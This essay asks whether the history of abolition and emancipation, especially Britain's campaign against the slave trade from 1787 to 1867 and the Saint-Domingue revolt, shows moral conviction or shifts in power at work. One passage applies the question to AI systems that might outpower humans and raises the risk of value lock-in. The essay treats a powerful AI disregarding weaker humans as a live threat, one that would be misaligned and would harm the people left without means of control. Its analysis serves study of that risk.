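# Abolition, decolonization, apology and restitution as evidence for an expanding moral circle

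## The expanding moral circle and how to test it against history

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society treats as mattering for their own sake. Historians and philosophers who write about an expanding moral circle hold that it has grown over time, from the family or tribe towards all of humanity and perhaps to animals.

Much of the evidence for an expanding moral circle comes from dealings between strong and weak peoples. Since the late eighteenth century powerful states have outlawed slavery, given up most of their colonies, recognised some of the land rights of indigenous peoples, apologised for past wrongs and returned part of what they took. This may have happened because the strong came to care about the weak, or because the weak became harder to dominate and dominating them stopped being profitable. The difference matters for predicting how a stronger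 party will treat a weaker one.

### From Hierocles to Singer

The image of the circle is ancient. *Hierocles the Stoic* (Ramelli, 2009) includes a passage in which Hierocles, a Stoic philosopher of the early second century, describes each person as standing at the centre of many circles. The smallest surrounds the person's mind and includes the body. The second contains parents, siblings, wife and children, and the third contains uncles, aunts, grandparents, nephews, nieces and cousins. The remaining relatives come next, followed by the local district, the tribe, the city, and then neighbouring cities and people of the same ethnicity. The outermost circle contains the entire human race.

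Hierocles advised his readers to draw the circles inward, treating the people in each circle more like those in the next one in. He conceded that distance in blood takes away some goodwill and asked for effort to make up the difference. He recommended calling cousins "brothers" because the name would strengthen that goodwill. He was advising individuals and made no claim about history. His advice also left household slavery as it was. Elsewhere in the extracts that Ramelli prints, a good wife takes charge of the slaves and spins wool alongside her slave girls.

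The claim about history came much later. In *Moral circle expansion*, which argues for extending moral concern to all beings capable of good and bad experiences, Anthis and Paez (2021) credit the historian William Edward Hartpole Lecky with the first discussion of an expanding circle. Lecky wrote in 1869 that benevolent feelings at first extend only to the family, and that the circle then widens to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally the animal world. He was trying to explain why, if human beings share a moral sense, the best Romans saw nothing wrong in gladiators killing each other for sport. He answered that the moral standard differs from age to age but the direction of improvement stays the same.

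Lecky doubted that intelligence improves morals in any simple way. He observed that the individuals and ages most distinguished for intellect have not been the most distinguished for moral excellence. He did trace most moral change to intellectual causes, but he thought that they worked mainly by changing how people lived, and that people's pursuits shape their morals more than their opinions do.

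The philosopher Peter Singer gave reasoning a more direct role. In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) argued that altruism began as a genetically based drive to protect kin and community, and that the capacity to reason turned it into an ethic that people choose. The Prindle Institute (2016), an American ethics centre, explains the mechanism with stolen apples. If I claim the right to take your apples but deny you the right to take mine, our group will ask what makes me special, and "because I am me" will satisfy nobody else. I have to offer a disinterested reason, one that gives no member's interests extra weight. Once a group's members have learned to argue in this way, they can also ask why the interests of people in their group should count for more than those of outsiders.

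*Peter Singer on the Expanding Circle* (Animal Ethics, 2004) reproduces a passage in which Singer concludes that the moral circle can justifiably stop expanding only when it includes every being able to feel pleasure or pain. That covers most animals, though he was unsure about oysters. He asked for equal consideration of similar interests, which still allows treating a human and a mouse very differently. He also wrote that equal consideration for animals probably seemed no more bizarre to his contemporaries than equal consideration for black people had seemed three hundred years earlier.

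Singer's argument is weaker when it extends to outsiders. Members of a group can demand good reasons from one another and refuse to cooperate with a thief who offers a bad one. Outsiders who cannot make themselves heard have no such sanction, so only the discomfort of being inconsistent pushes the reasoner to consider them. Singer's logic cannot settle whether that discomfort can make a strong group give up something it values, so historical evidence is needed.

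### What counts as an expansion

Anthis and Paez define a community's moral circle as having expanded since some earlier time if, and only if, a number of entities that then received less than full moral consideration now receive more. A partial gain is enough, so a state that frees its slaves but denies them the vote has still expanded its circle. The definition is neutral about whether the change was right, so two people can agree that an expansion happened even if one of them thinks it was a mistake.

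The definition counts gains without subtracting losses. Suppose a society stops caring about one group of 1,000 and starts caring about two groups of 100 each. Its circle now includes one more group but 800 fewer individuals. As examples of real losses, Anthis and Paez note that some societies now give less weight to the wishes of dead ancestors than they used to, and that some Roman philosophers included all animals in their discussions of natural rights while modern philosophers drew the line more narrowly.

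They also distinguish two ways of measuring a circle. The attitudinal circle consists of the beings that people say matter, and the behavioural circle consists of the beings that people's choices suggest matter to them. The two can differ widely. Around 87 per cent of American adults believe that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do, yet around 99 per cent of the country's farmed animals live on factory farms. Votes and laws fall somewhere in between, since they express attitudes but have more at stake than survey answers.

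The distinction between attitudes and action is essential in historical cases. Sermons, petitions and speeches in parliament are evidence of attitudes, while the end of slave voyages, troop withdrawals and land transfers are evidence of action. Action can also change without a change in attitudes, because a government may free people it still despises if holding them has become too expensive.

### The convergence argument

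The trend since the late eighteenth century supports a prediction about the future only with the help of further steps. The convergence argument is the claim that as agents grow more knowledgeable and cooperative, their values tend towards concern for all, weaker parties included. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Over the past two and a half centuries, powerful societies have come to give more moral consideration to peoples whom they used to dominate.
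2. The main cause was moral conviction, which grew as people learned more, reasoned better and cooperated more widely.
3. Knowledge, reasoning and cooperation have this effect on agents in general, and not only on human beings in the circumstances of those centuries.
4. More advanced agents will know more, reason better and cooperate more than present-day people do.
5. Nothing else about such agents, such as their goals or their freedom from retaliation, will cancel the effect.
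6. Therefore more advanced agents will tend to care about weaker parties, including those who have no means of compelling them.

Historians can say a good deal about whether the moral circle has expanded and why, but much less about whether the same causes would affect agents in general, because every agent in the historical record is human. Extending the conclusion to non-human agents depends on something like Singer's view that impartiality follows from reasoning itself.

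Some evidence suggests that concern for one excluded group carries over to others. William Wilberforce, the British politician who campaigned against the slave trade, was also a founder of the society that became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill opposed slavery, argued for the equality of men and women, and thought that animals deserved moral consideration. Anthis and Paez cite all three. But these were unusual people, and their example does not show that whole societies change in the same way. Anthis and Paez say that further expansion is not inevitable, and that economic growth or technology may have caused most of the change. They also list the drivers of moral progress that the psychologist Steven Pinker has proposed: strong government, commerce, feminization, cosmopolitanism and reason. Commerce and strong government can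 restrain people without changing what they care about.

The argument matters to people who think about artificial intelligence because humans may one day be the weaker party. If it is sound, AI systems that exceeded people in knowledge and power would tend to treat people well even when nobody could force them to. Otherwise, people would have to depend on the goals that developers gave the systems and on whatever control humans had kept. Anthis and Paez mention a related concern, value lock-in, in which an AI becomes society's main decision-maker and the values of that moment persist. A moral circle that was too narrow at that point might never widen.

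### The power-shift explanation

The rival explanation starts from the same trend and gives it a different cause. In its view the strong gave way when the weak gained leverage or when domination stopped paying. Leverage can mean arms, votes, allies, or the ability to stop work. The corresponding premises are:

1. Over the past two and a half centuries, powerful societies have come to give more moral consideration to peoples whom they used to dominate.
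2. Before they did so, the dominated had gained leverage, or the cost of domination had risen above its return.
3. Where neither had happened, the strong generally kept what they held, even when moral arguments against them were well known.
4. Moral language therefore accompanied or justified the change but did not decide it.
5. An agent far stronger than everyone else would face no such leverage and few such costs.
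6. Therefore the historical trend gives no reason to expect that such an agent would care about weaker parties.

The conclusion is only that the trend gives no grounds for confidence that a much stronger agent would care about the weak. Such an agent might still do so for reasons unrelated to this history.

If conviction drives change, some strong states should give up domination while it is still easy and profitable, and accept a real loss. If power drives it, concessions should cluster after revolts, wars and falling profits, and moral campaigns should fail until one of those arrives. Anthis and Paez discuss one test, the British slave trade, which Parliament outlawed in 1807. Citing the historian Seymour Drescher, they conclude that the trade was highly profitable in the years before abolition and that a social movement with moral aims was the primary cause of abolition. The high profits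 count against falling profits as the cause, but they don't show whether enslaved people had gained leverage by resisting.

Cases will often be mixed. Campaigners can raise the cost of domination by refusing to buy its products or by voting out ministers, and a revolt can make legislators listen to moral arguments that they had ignored for years. The stronger party is also seldom a single agent. Voters who condemn a plantation rarely own it, so their consciences may cost them little, while the owner gives way only because the state is stronger than he is. (Philosophers dispute, besides, whether changes like these amount to moral progress at all, which is a different question from what caused them.)

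### Motive and timing

Why a stronger party changes its conduct is a separate question from when it does so. A government may feel genuine remorse towards a people a generation after the last fluent speakers of their language died. An occupying army may withdraw only because it fears defeat, and still spare a population it would otherwise have destroyed.

Late extension is moral recognition that comes after most of the harm has been done. Some of that harm is irreversible. Recognising the dead as equals does nothing for them, and it cannot bring back a people or a language that has been lost, though land and museum objects can still be returned.

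The convergence argument is about motive and doesn't establish when the concern it predicts will arise, so even if every premise is true, that concern could come too late to help a particular weaker party. To rely on the argument, that party needs to know that the concern will come while there is still something left to protect, and that it will show in actions as well as attitudes.

### Four questions for each case

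Four questions help to keep these matters apart:

1. Who pressed for the change?
2. What had shifted in power or cost?
3. What did the stronger party pay?
4. How much harm could still be prevented or undone?

Pressure and shifts in power help explain why a concession was made. The sacrifice involved is a check on sincerity, because a concession that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of conviction. The amount of harm that could still be prevented or repaired shows only how early or late the concession came.

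In an invented case, a coastal kingdom conquers an island of 10,000 people, seizes its fishing grounds and forces the islanders to work in salt pans. In the fortieth year, clergy in the capital begin to petition against the forced labour, and ministers ignore them for fifteen years. Then miners find cheap rock salt on the mainland, the pans lose most of their profit, and the islanders stop work. Two years later the kingdom abolishes forced labour, compensates the owners of the pans out of taxes and gives back half of the fishing grounds, which are still profitable. By then disease and overwork have reduced the islanders to 4,000, and only a few old people speak the island's language.

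The clergy pressed for the change, and so did the islanders when they stopped work. By then, both the price of salt and the islanders' willingness to obey had changed. Fifteen years of petitions had failed, but a law followed within two years of the strike, which suggests that the islanders' power was the main cause. The evidence from what the reform cost is more mixed. Abolishing forced labour cost the owners little, since their profits had already collapsed and taxpayers compensated them. Handing back good fishing grounds was a real loss, and it is the best evidence of conviction in the case, unless ministers did it to prevent another strike. The minutes of their meetings might show which. The law freed 4,000 people and their descendants and restored part of their livelihood, but it could not help those who had already died and probably did very little for the language.

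If a rival navy had driven the kingdom off the island in the third year, only to protect its own trade, most of the islanders would have survived and kept their language, even if nobody's moral circle had grown. If the clergy had instead won in the fifty-seventh year by persuasion alone, with no strike and the pans still making money, that would be strong evidence that conviction can move a powerful state, but the island's population would still have fallen by 6,000.

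## Ending the British slave trade, 1787–1867

In 1807 the British Parliament outlawed the trade in enslaved Africans, and for the next sixty years British governments tried to make other countries give it up. Lecky, who described the widening circle of benevolence in 1869, counted England's crusade against slavery "among the three or four perfectly virtuous acts recorded in the history of nations". The historian David Brion Davis thought Lecky was basically right, according to a 2006 review by Howard Temperley quoted on The Victorian Web.

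Britain's campaign against the slave trade is the strongest historical case for the convergence argument. The captives had no vote in Britain and no obvious way to punish it, and British merchants and planters were profiting from their enslavement. Britain nevertheless gave up its own trade, then spent money and lost lives to stop other countries' trade.

### The trade at its height

At the end of the eighteenth century Britain controlled about 40 per cent of European slave trading on the African coast, according to Anti-Slavery International (2017). The prime minister, William Pitt the Younger, said that no nation in Europe had "plunged so deeply into this guilt as Great Britain". Royal Museums Greenwich counts around 1,340 slaving voyages from British ports between 1791 and 1800, which carried nearly 400,000 Africans to the Americas.

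*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape 1999) puts the British share higher, at 52 per cent of the captives shipped between 1791 and 1805. British colonies also grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. Trade with the West Indies was worth more to Britain than all its other trade with the empire. It peaked at 21 per cent of British overseas trade in 1803–07, just as Parliament was moving to end the supply of new enslaved workers.

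### The campaign of 1787 and the Act of 1807

Two American Quakers, members of a pacifist Protestant sect, petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783. In 1787 British abolitionists founded a committee in London to coordinate local groups across the country. They campaigned against the trade rather than slavery itself because they expected slavery to decline once planters could no longer buy new captives.

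Nearly all the campaign's money and organisation came from Dissenters, Protestants who worshipped outside the established Church of England. For many years they stayed out of the public leadership. Most of their sects avoided direct involvement in politics, and their known sympathy for other reforms would have alarmed the landowners who filled Parliament. Thomas Clarkson, an early organiser, and William Wilberforce, who led the cause in the House of Commons, were Anglicans whom conservatives found less threatening.

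In 1788 abolitionists sent Parliament 102 petitions with probably more than 60,000 signatures. In 1791–92 they sent 519, with about 390,000 signatures, equal to just under a fifth of the adult men in the country. More people signed than had voted in the election of that Parliament. The Commons rejected an abolition bill in 1791 and passed bills in 1792 and 1793, but the House of Lords shelved them.

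The French Revolution then frightened conservatives into opposing all reform. Although few abolitionists were republicans, all republicans supported abolition, and the new French regime had abolished slavery, so the cause looked dangerous. Abolition bills failed narrowly in the Commons six times between 1795 and 1805. Much of the British establishment was openly hostile. Petley (2015) quotes a letter that Admiral Nelson wrote from his flagship to a sugar planter, promising to speak against "the damnable and cursed doctrine of Wilberforce and his hypocritical allies".

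By 1806 the politics had shifted in favour of abolition. Napoleon had restored slavery in 1802, so British politicians could present abolition as proof of their superiority to France. The navy had defeated the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar in 1805, which made the empire safer. Pitt, who had voted for abolition without making it a government measure, died in January 1806. The Whigs, the more reform-minded of the two aristocratic parties, dominated the coalition that followed, which was the first government determined to end the trade.

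In May 1806 Parliament abolished the slave trade to the French colonies that Britain had captured. Ministers at first defended the bill on grounds of national interest, arguing that Britain would probably have to return these colonies after the war and should not strengthen them first. An opponent accused the prime minister, Lord Grenville, of bringing in abolition in disguise. Grenville replied that if this were true he would be glad, "not of the disguise, but of the abolition". The episode runs against the power-shift explanation, which treats moral language as a cover for interest, because ministers hid a moral aim behind arguments about national interest.

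At four in the morning on 24 February 1807, after a ten-hour debate, the Commons voted to abolish the whole British slave trade, according to Sky History's *The blockade of Africa*. Parliament banned slave imports into the British West Indies, forbade British subjects to take part in the trade and closed British ports to foreign slavers.

The 1807 Act did not free anyone whom British subjects already held. Abolitionists soon found that planters treated their slaves no better than before. In the Cape Colony, in what is now South Africa, the end of legal imports raised slave prices, and households went on accumulating slaves for decades. In *Capital and Coercion*, Martins (2026) used digitised tax censuses to argue that owners valued enslaved people as financial assets as well as for their labour.

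### Patrols, treaties and coercion

Britain's withdrawal left most of the trade's markets open. The historian David Eltis argues that two-thirds of all enslaved people ended up in Spanish and Portuguese America, according to a catalogue note at Royal Museums Greenwich. Abolitionists had expected other countries to follow Britain's example, but few did. In June 1814 the campaigners collected a record 750,000 signatures and pushed the government to seek a general ban at the Vienna peace negotiations, where it won few useful concessions.

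Nearly every Atlantic slave-trading state did agree in principle to end the trade, among them Spain and Portugal in 1817 and Brazil in 1826. The difficulty was enforcement. International law protected merchant ships in peacetime, so the Royal Navy could not stop a foreign slaver without the consent of the country whose flag it flew. Britain asked each government for three things:

- a mutual right of search, which allowed the warships of either country to search ships under the other's flag;
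- joint courts, with officials from both countries, to try the crews and ships that the navy seized;
- the power to condemn a ship that was plainly fitted out for slaving, even with no captives on board.

Other governments resisted British searches of their ships as an insult to their sovereignty. When one agreed, slave traders flew the flag of a country that had not, often the United States.

The navy kept a squadron off West Africa from 1819 to 1869. It averaged fewer than ten ships before 1835, about fifteen from then until 1843, and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. At first the Admiralty gave the work little priority. Lord Palmerston, foreign secretary for most of the 1830s and later prime minister, complained that the navy could be relied on to send its oldest and slowest ships to Africa (quoted in Unseen Histories, *The Royal Navy's Campaign to Suppress the Slave Trade with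 Stephen Taylor*).

After 1835 British diplomacy became more aggressive. Spain accepted a model treaty that year, although its colony Cuba kept importing captives. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and three years later Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. Brazil announced in 1845 that it would withdraw from its own treaty, and Parliament responded by authorising searches of Brazilian ships too. The navy captured nearly 400 ships in the next five years, according to The Critic's *The Royal Navy in the front line against slavery*. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and sent pursuit parties inland, and Brazil gave in that September.

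Britain was far more cautious with countries that could retaliate. In 1841 it claimed a right to check whether ships under the American flag were really American, but it dropped the claim when the United States objected strongly. In 1845 it suspended its search agreement with France because of public anger there. In 1858 it began to seize slave ships in Cuban waters, then withdrew for fear that the United States might take Cuba. Cuba, the last large market, banned slave imports in 1867, only after the United States had accepted mutual search in 1862.

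Conviction may explain why Britain wanted to end the trade, but Portugal and Brazil stopped because Britain was stronger and forced them to. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that direct British efforts accounted for about 80 per cent of the trade's elimination, and independent French and American decisions for the rest.

### What Britain paid

Kaufmann and Pape studied this campaign to learn when a state will make a large sacrifice for foreigners. They define a costly international moral action as one that a government justifies on moral grounds and that, on balance, harms its own citizens in wealth, lives or security. Many of those citizens must also know about the harm, and the policy's strongest supporters must bear part of it. Without that last condition, a small group could act on its principles and leave everyone else to bear the harm.

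They estimated the economic cost as a yearly average over the sixty years from 1808 to 1867:

| Source of loss | Percentage of national income |
|---|---|
| Diplomatic, legal and naval costs of suppression | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners at emancipation | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost trade in slaves and in goods supplied to slavers | 0.55 |
| Fall in exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
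| Fall in exports to Britain's Caribbean colonies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for consumers in Britain | 0.24 |
| Total as Kaufmann and Pape give it | 1.78 |

The eight items add up to 1.95, not 1.78. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, so Kaufmann and Pape may have left that item out of the total to avoid counting the same goods twice, as exports and as supplies to slave traders. They do not explain in the article how they calculated each item.

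Government payments for suppression and compensation come to 0.14 per cent of national income, about 8 per cent of the total cost. Nearly all the rest is lost British business, and its size depends on a comparison with a hypothetical Britain that kept trading in captives and using their labour on its plantations. The total also includes the cost of emancipation, so it overstates the cost of suppressing the slave trade alone.

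Even so, the sum was large compared with modern foreign aid. Between 1975 and 1996, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of national product in untied aid (aid that the recipient need not spend on the donor's goods). Norway, the most generous, gave 1 per cent, including tied aid.

About 5,000 British people died in the effort to end the slave trade, mostly from disease. Kaufmann and Pape count sailors, soldiers in the West African garrisons, members of inland expeditions and officials of the joint court in Sierra Leone. They calculate that the same share of the United States population in the late 1990s would have been 55,000 people. Taylor (2024) reports that the West Africa squadron lost a quarter of its force in 1829, mainly to yellow fever.

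The campaign also made Britain less secure. French anger over searches at sea helped keep Britain and France apart in the early 1840s, and the loss of France as an ally pushed Britain towards Russia. Kaufmann and Pape argue that this friendship encouraged the Tsar to act more boldly against the Ottoman Empire, because he did not expect British opposition, and so contributed to the Crimean War.

Abolitionist leaders usually played down the costs of abolition, but opponents publicised them, and some supporters accepted them openly. In a 1789 petition against the trade, 769 Sheffield cutlers said they expected to lose exports to Africa if it was abolished.

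Sugar was a harder test, because almost every household would have saved money by buying slave-grown sugar. Import duties that favoured sugar from Britain's own colonies cost consumers between £5 million and £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. The total was more than twice the £20 million that Parliament had voted to compensate slave owners. When the Whig government tried to remove the preference in 1841, abolitionists helped to bring down the government.

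In 1846, however, Parliament equalised the sugar duties, and cheaper access to the British market increased the demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba. By the late 1840s slavers were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, close to the record of the 1780s. Britain was buying slave-grown sugar while its navy pursued the ships that supplied the plantations with slaves. Kaufmann and Pape consider the 1846 change the only time that public mobilisation against the abolitionists defeated them. *Free Trade, Free Labour, and Slave Sugar in Victorian Britain* (2010) offers a less cynical reading, in which the dispute was between two schools of anti-slavery thought. One held that slave labour was both immoral and less productive than free labour, so it would lose out in an open market. The other accepted that slavery could be profitable and expected its punishment to come from outside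 the market.

### The economic explanation and its critics

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the Trinidadian historian Eric Williams argued that slavery in the British sugar islands was in decline and that abolition and emancipation served the progress of British capitalism. If the slave economy was already failing, Britain gave up little by leaving it. Walvin, in *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?*, credits Williams with the view, which became the general consensus, that Britain turned against the trade and then slavery for economic reasons.

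Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977), whose title presents abolition as a kind of economic suicide. He argued that the trade, sugar output and the West Indies' share of British commerce were all high or rising when Parliament acted, and that the decline came afterwards. In the thirty-five years after 1807, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25 per cent, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210 per cent. Britain's share of world sugar fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent by 1850. Kaufmann and Pape, who draw on Drescher's figures, call the decline thesis discredited.

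Economic rivalry seems a weak explanation for the patrols. Once Britain had banned its own slave trade, it had a reason to deny new slaves to its competitors, and Williams pointed out that West Indian planters supported action against the foreign trade for this reason. But by the late 1830s, when Britain began to press hard, the planters had no political influence left, and nearly everyone else in Britain stood to pay more for sugar and coffee if the foreign trade ended. Other trade with Africa did not grow as hoped, and the naval stations in West Africa became useful for empire only in the 1880s, which nobody could have foreseen in 1807. In Temperley's summary of Davis, Britain would have served its interests best by expanding the slave trade and outproducing Cuba and Brazil.

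Economic interest may still have affected the timing of particular steps. *British Empire and the Suppression of the Slave Trade to Brazil* connects the end of the Brazilian trade with Britain's experiment in free trade and the reorganisation of its empire. This claim differs from Williams's because it concerns how the campaign ended, not why Britain began it when profits from the slave trade were at their height.

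### From disapproval to action

If self-interest did not end the trade, why did moral conviction take so long to do so? Kaufmann and Pape write that by the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons already regarded slavery as immoral, because it violated a right to liberty that belonged to all men. Yet no significant group demanded action before the early 1780s.

Historians disagree about how common this disapproval was. According to History Reclaimed, Adam Hochschild claims that nine out of ten Londoners in 1787 would have laughed at anyone who told them that slavery was wrong and must stop. His claim is easier to reconcile with widespread disapproval if people thought slavery was wrong in the abstract but found the idea of ending it absurd.

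Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University, made this gap the subject of his book *Moral Capital*. In an interview with Asterisk magazine, he compared eighteenth-century attitudes to slavery with modern attitudes to meat: many people know the practice is cruel but carry on because it is normal and they do not see it happen. He thinks people rarely mobilise around their ethical beliefs.

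Brown argues that the American war for independence created the conditions for a British movement against the slave trade, not that it caused the movement. Before the war, nearly everyone in the British Empire except the enslaved benefited from slavery, and politicians had little reason to raise it. Any interference from London would also have threatened slaveholders on both sides of the quarrel between Parliament and its Caribbean and North American colonies. In the 1770s, American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery while the British blamed American planters. Both sides used the issue as a weapon, but the accusations made sense only because both thought slavery was blameworthy. Little changed at first, but in the late 1780s, after the war, a group formed to persuade the British authorities to end the trade.

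Brown also gives some credit to changes in ideas, more than he did in his book. Lawyers had long defended slavery as a merciful alternative to killing prisoners of war, but by mid-century people had begun to see this as a convenient fiction. People had also come to see strong feeling as something to admire, not just something to control.

Brown found almost no abolitionist whose only purpose was to help the enslaved. Quakers first gave up slaveholding to prove that they were true Quakers. Clarkson, in his early twenties when the movement began, saw it as a way to make his name. Brown denies that such motives made abolitionists insincere, but he says that none of them really asked enslaved people what they wanted, and that nearly all expected freed people to go on working for others. By Anthis and Paez's definition, this was still a partial expansion of the moral circle.

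### Why the abolitionists accepted the cost

Kaufmann and Pape also argue that the decisive motive was domestic. Dissenters held that Africans, as children of God, possessed reason and could attain salvation, and that slavery kept them from it. But their urgency came from what they believed slavery was doing to England. They believed that God rewards and punishes nations, and that sins spread, so corruption in the colonies would ruin institutions at home. In the pamphlet that began mass agitation in 1783, Quakers asked whether "this great iniquity" could go unpunished. Many people saw the loss of the American colonies that year as a sign of God's anger, so the war may have turned opinion into action in a second way. In 1807 James Stephen, an abolitionist lawyer, told his readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the reason England faced war and possible revolution.

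Dissenters also had grievances against the people who defended slavery. The law barred them from universities and some public offices, and made them pay tithes to the Church of England. In the colonies, planters harassed and even killed their missionaries, and the Church itself owned two slave plantations in Barbados. Dissenters compared their own treatment with the slaves' and saw the planters, the aristocracy and the Church as a single system of arbitrary power. Defeating slavery would weaken that system in England too.

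Kaufmann and Pape conclude that concern for all humanity led the British to disapprove of slavery but was not enough to make them pay to end it. They call the abolitionists' programme for freed Africans cultural imperialism, because the abolitionists wanted to turn people whose cultures they neither knew nor respected into pious Christians and obedient workers. From this they infer that costly action for foreigners may be most likely when it is part of a campaign to reform the society that pays for it.

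This weakens the convergence argument, though less than it may seem. Abolitionists who feared divine punishment for slavery thought it a sin, and they thought so partly because of what it did to Africans. Concern for the captives was therefore part of their motive, even where fear for England drove them to act. The harder problem for the convergence argument is that this fear depended on beliefs that not every knowledgeable and cooperative agent will share. A nation that disapproved of slavery just as much, but felt secure and at peace with God, might have done nothing.

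Abolitionists needed votes in Parliament as well as conviction. In 1807 Wilberforce could count on about thirty committed abolitionists in the Commons, known as the Saints, while the West Indian interest could count on roughly twenty to thirty-six members. Everyone else was open to persuasion. Tory leaders, whose party usually controlled the government, needed to look responsive to the public, and banning the slave trade was a much smaller concession than widening the vote or granting equal rights to Catholics. For the Whigs, the ban was the part of their reform programme that met the least resistance. Kaufmann and Pape call such a bargain a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two groups trade votes on each other's favourite issues, but the Saints agreed only on slavery and had no votes to trade. The other parties to the bargain gained only some of the movement's popularity.

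Dissenters became more powerful after the Reform Act of 1832 gave many of them the vote. They then made up about 6 per cent of adults in England but an estimated 21 per cent of the electorate. In the elections from 1835 to 1857, the gap between the main parties was 4 to 16 per cent of the national vote, so the Dissenters could decide which party governed. Politicians knew what the patrols cost but found it safer to continue them. Kaufmann and Pape consider this domestic balance of power the most important cause, ahead of religious belief and far ahead of the influence of foreign campaigners.

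*The Long Campaign* (2025), by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, examines the motives behind Britain's naval patrols against the slave trade. It uses new archival data on the patrols' growth and effectiveness, along with Parliament's votes on proposals to end them. According to Marginal Revolution's summary, *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the dominant factor in support for the patrols was ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade and belief in abolition as a moral cause. The navy kept ships off West Africa even during the Opium Wars and the Crimean War, with no direct economic benefit to Britain. The finding persuaded the blogger, who normally teaches students to look for interests behind political decisions.

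Votes are better evidence of conviction than speeches are, because members who supported the patrols were choosing to spend public money and risk sailors' lives. But a member might have voted for the patrols because he hated the slave trade himself, or because his constituents did and could remove him. Some arguments had little to do with either motive. According to Kaufmann and Pape, the claim that withdrawal would damage national prestige helped defeat an 1850 attempt to bring the African squadron home. Gwee and Tan's result is therefore strong evidence against profit as the motive, but it does not show whether members opposed the slave trade themselves or feared voters who did.

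### The four questions

Religious and middle-class campaigners in Britain pressed for abolition, and most had never met the people they were trying to help. Enslaved people in the colonies resisted, and their revolts help explain emancipation more directly than they explain the naval patrols against the slave trade.

Between the failed bills of the 1790s and the Act of 1807, ending the slave trade became less politically risky as fear of revolution eased, and Parliament came to need public approval more. The trade's profits did not fall over this period. After 1832 the vote gave campaigners direct leverage. The captives gained no leverage in Britain, so the power-shift explanation fits this case only if it includes power that other people used on their behalf.

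To end the slave trade, Britain lost commerce and lives, paid more for sugar and strained its alliances. Losses this large are hard to explain unless some of the people involved acted from conviction. But the burden was uneven. Slave merchants lost a whole business, while a Dissenting shopkeeper lost a little on his sugar and gained ground against the Church and aristocracy he resented.

Most of the harm had already happened by 1807. According to SlaveVoyages, a public database of slaving voyages, ships took roughly 12.5 million captives from Africa over the whole history of the trade. By Kaufmann and Pape's figures, ships carried an average of 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850, or 2.1 million in forty years. That is about one in six of all captives. The share taken after the 1807 Act was higher, because this total leaves out the years before 1811 and after 1850.

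The trade shrank. Ships landed 771,000 captives in the Americas in the 1790s, and if that rate had lasted from 1811 to 1850, nearly a million more people would have landed than did. Britain was not responsible for the whole difference, since the United States banned imports in 1808 and the revolution in Haiti had closed another large market. The clearest gain came after 1850, when Brazil stopped importing captives. At the pace of the late 1840s, the trade would have enslaved another 78,000 people each year.

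The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, according to Marginal Revolution. That is roughly one person for every fourteen whom slavers carried between 1811 and 1850. Their freedom was often limited. The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships* describes a lieutenant on a captured ship who accused an African man of stealing a piece of beef, tied him in the rigging with the beef hanging above him, and made the others walk around him as a warning.

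## Emancipation of the enslaved, 1791–1888

The laws that closed the Atlantic slave trade freed hardly anyone already enslaved in the Americas, where slavery lasted until 1888. In Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, enslaved people overthrew slavery by force. The British Parliament abolished it in the Caribbean colonies and paid the owners. The United States ended it during a civil war, and Brazil abolished it after enslaved workers began to leave the plantations in large numbers.

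Unlike captives on slave ships, enslaved people in the colonies could put pressure on Britain, because they worked the land, outnumbered whites in most of the Caribbean, and could strike, burn the crop or run away. Emancipation therefore shows more clearly than the abolition of the slave trade how much those in power conceded from conviction and how much under pressure.

### Saint-Domingue, 1791–1804

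Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, held about half a million enslaved people, the greatest concentration in the Atlantic world according to the Académie des sciences d'outre-mer (2026), a French learned society. The campaign in France on their behalf was small. The Society of the Friends of the Blacks, founded in Paris in 1788, called for an end to the slave trade and a gradual end to slavery, but achieved neither. In 1789 the revolutionary assembly declared that men are born free and equal in rights, but it did not abolish slavery in the colonies.

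In August 1791 enslaved people on the northern plain of Saint-Domingue, a French colony, rose in revolt and burned hundreds of plantations within weeks. By 1793 France was also at war with Britain and with Spain, which held the rest of the island and was arming the insurgents. Toussaint Louverture, one of the insurgents' commanders, was a former slave who had gained his freedom around 1770 and later run a small plantation with slaves.

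On 29 August 1793 Léger-Félicité Sonthonax, a commissioner sent from Paris to govern Saint-Domingue, declared the enslaved free without instructions to do so. Many historians treat his decree as a military measure. Barcellini (2026), in *Léger-Félicité Sonthonax, l’oublié de l’abolition, la première victime du wokisme*, an admiring opinion column, replies that Sonthonax had argued for abolition in the Paris press since 1790. The timing supports the historians' view. When Sonthonax arrived in 1792, he assured the colonists that France would keep slavery, and he changed course only when he needed the insurgents as soldiers. His earlier articles may explain why he was willing to take a step another commissioner would have refused.

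Sonthonax sent three deputies, one white, one black and one of mixed ancestry, to Paris to defend the decree. On 4 February 1794 the Convention, France's revolutionary parliament, abolished slavery in every French colony and paid the owners nothing. Georges Danton, one of its leaders, welcomed the vote as a blow against Britain. The Convention gave up little, since it had already lost control of the plantations. That spring Louverture brought several thousand men over to the French side.

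Napoleon Bonaparte restored slavery in the French colonies in 1802, eight years after France had abolished it. Peace with Britain had reopened the Atlantic to French fleets, and he sent an army to retake control of Saint-Domingue. In Guadeloupe, his troops re-enslaved people who had been free since 1794. Al Jazeera's *المرسوم الأسود* (2026), an Arabic article on French slavery and its legacy, reports that Nantes, the port that had sent out some 1,800 slaving voyages, celebrated the restoration.

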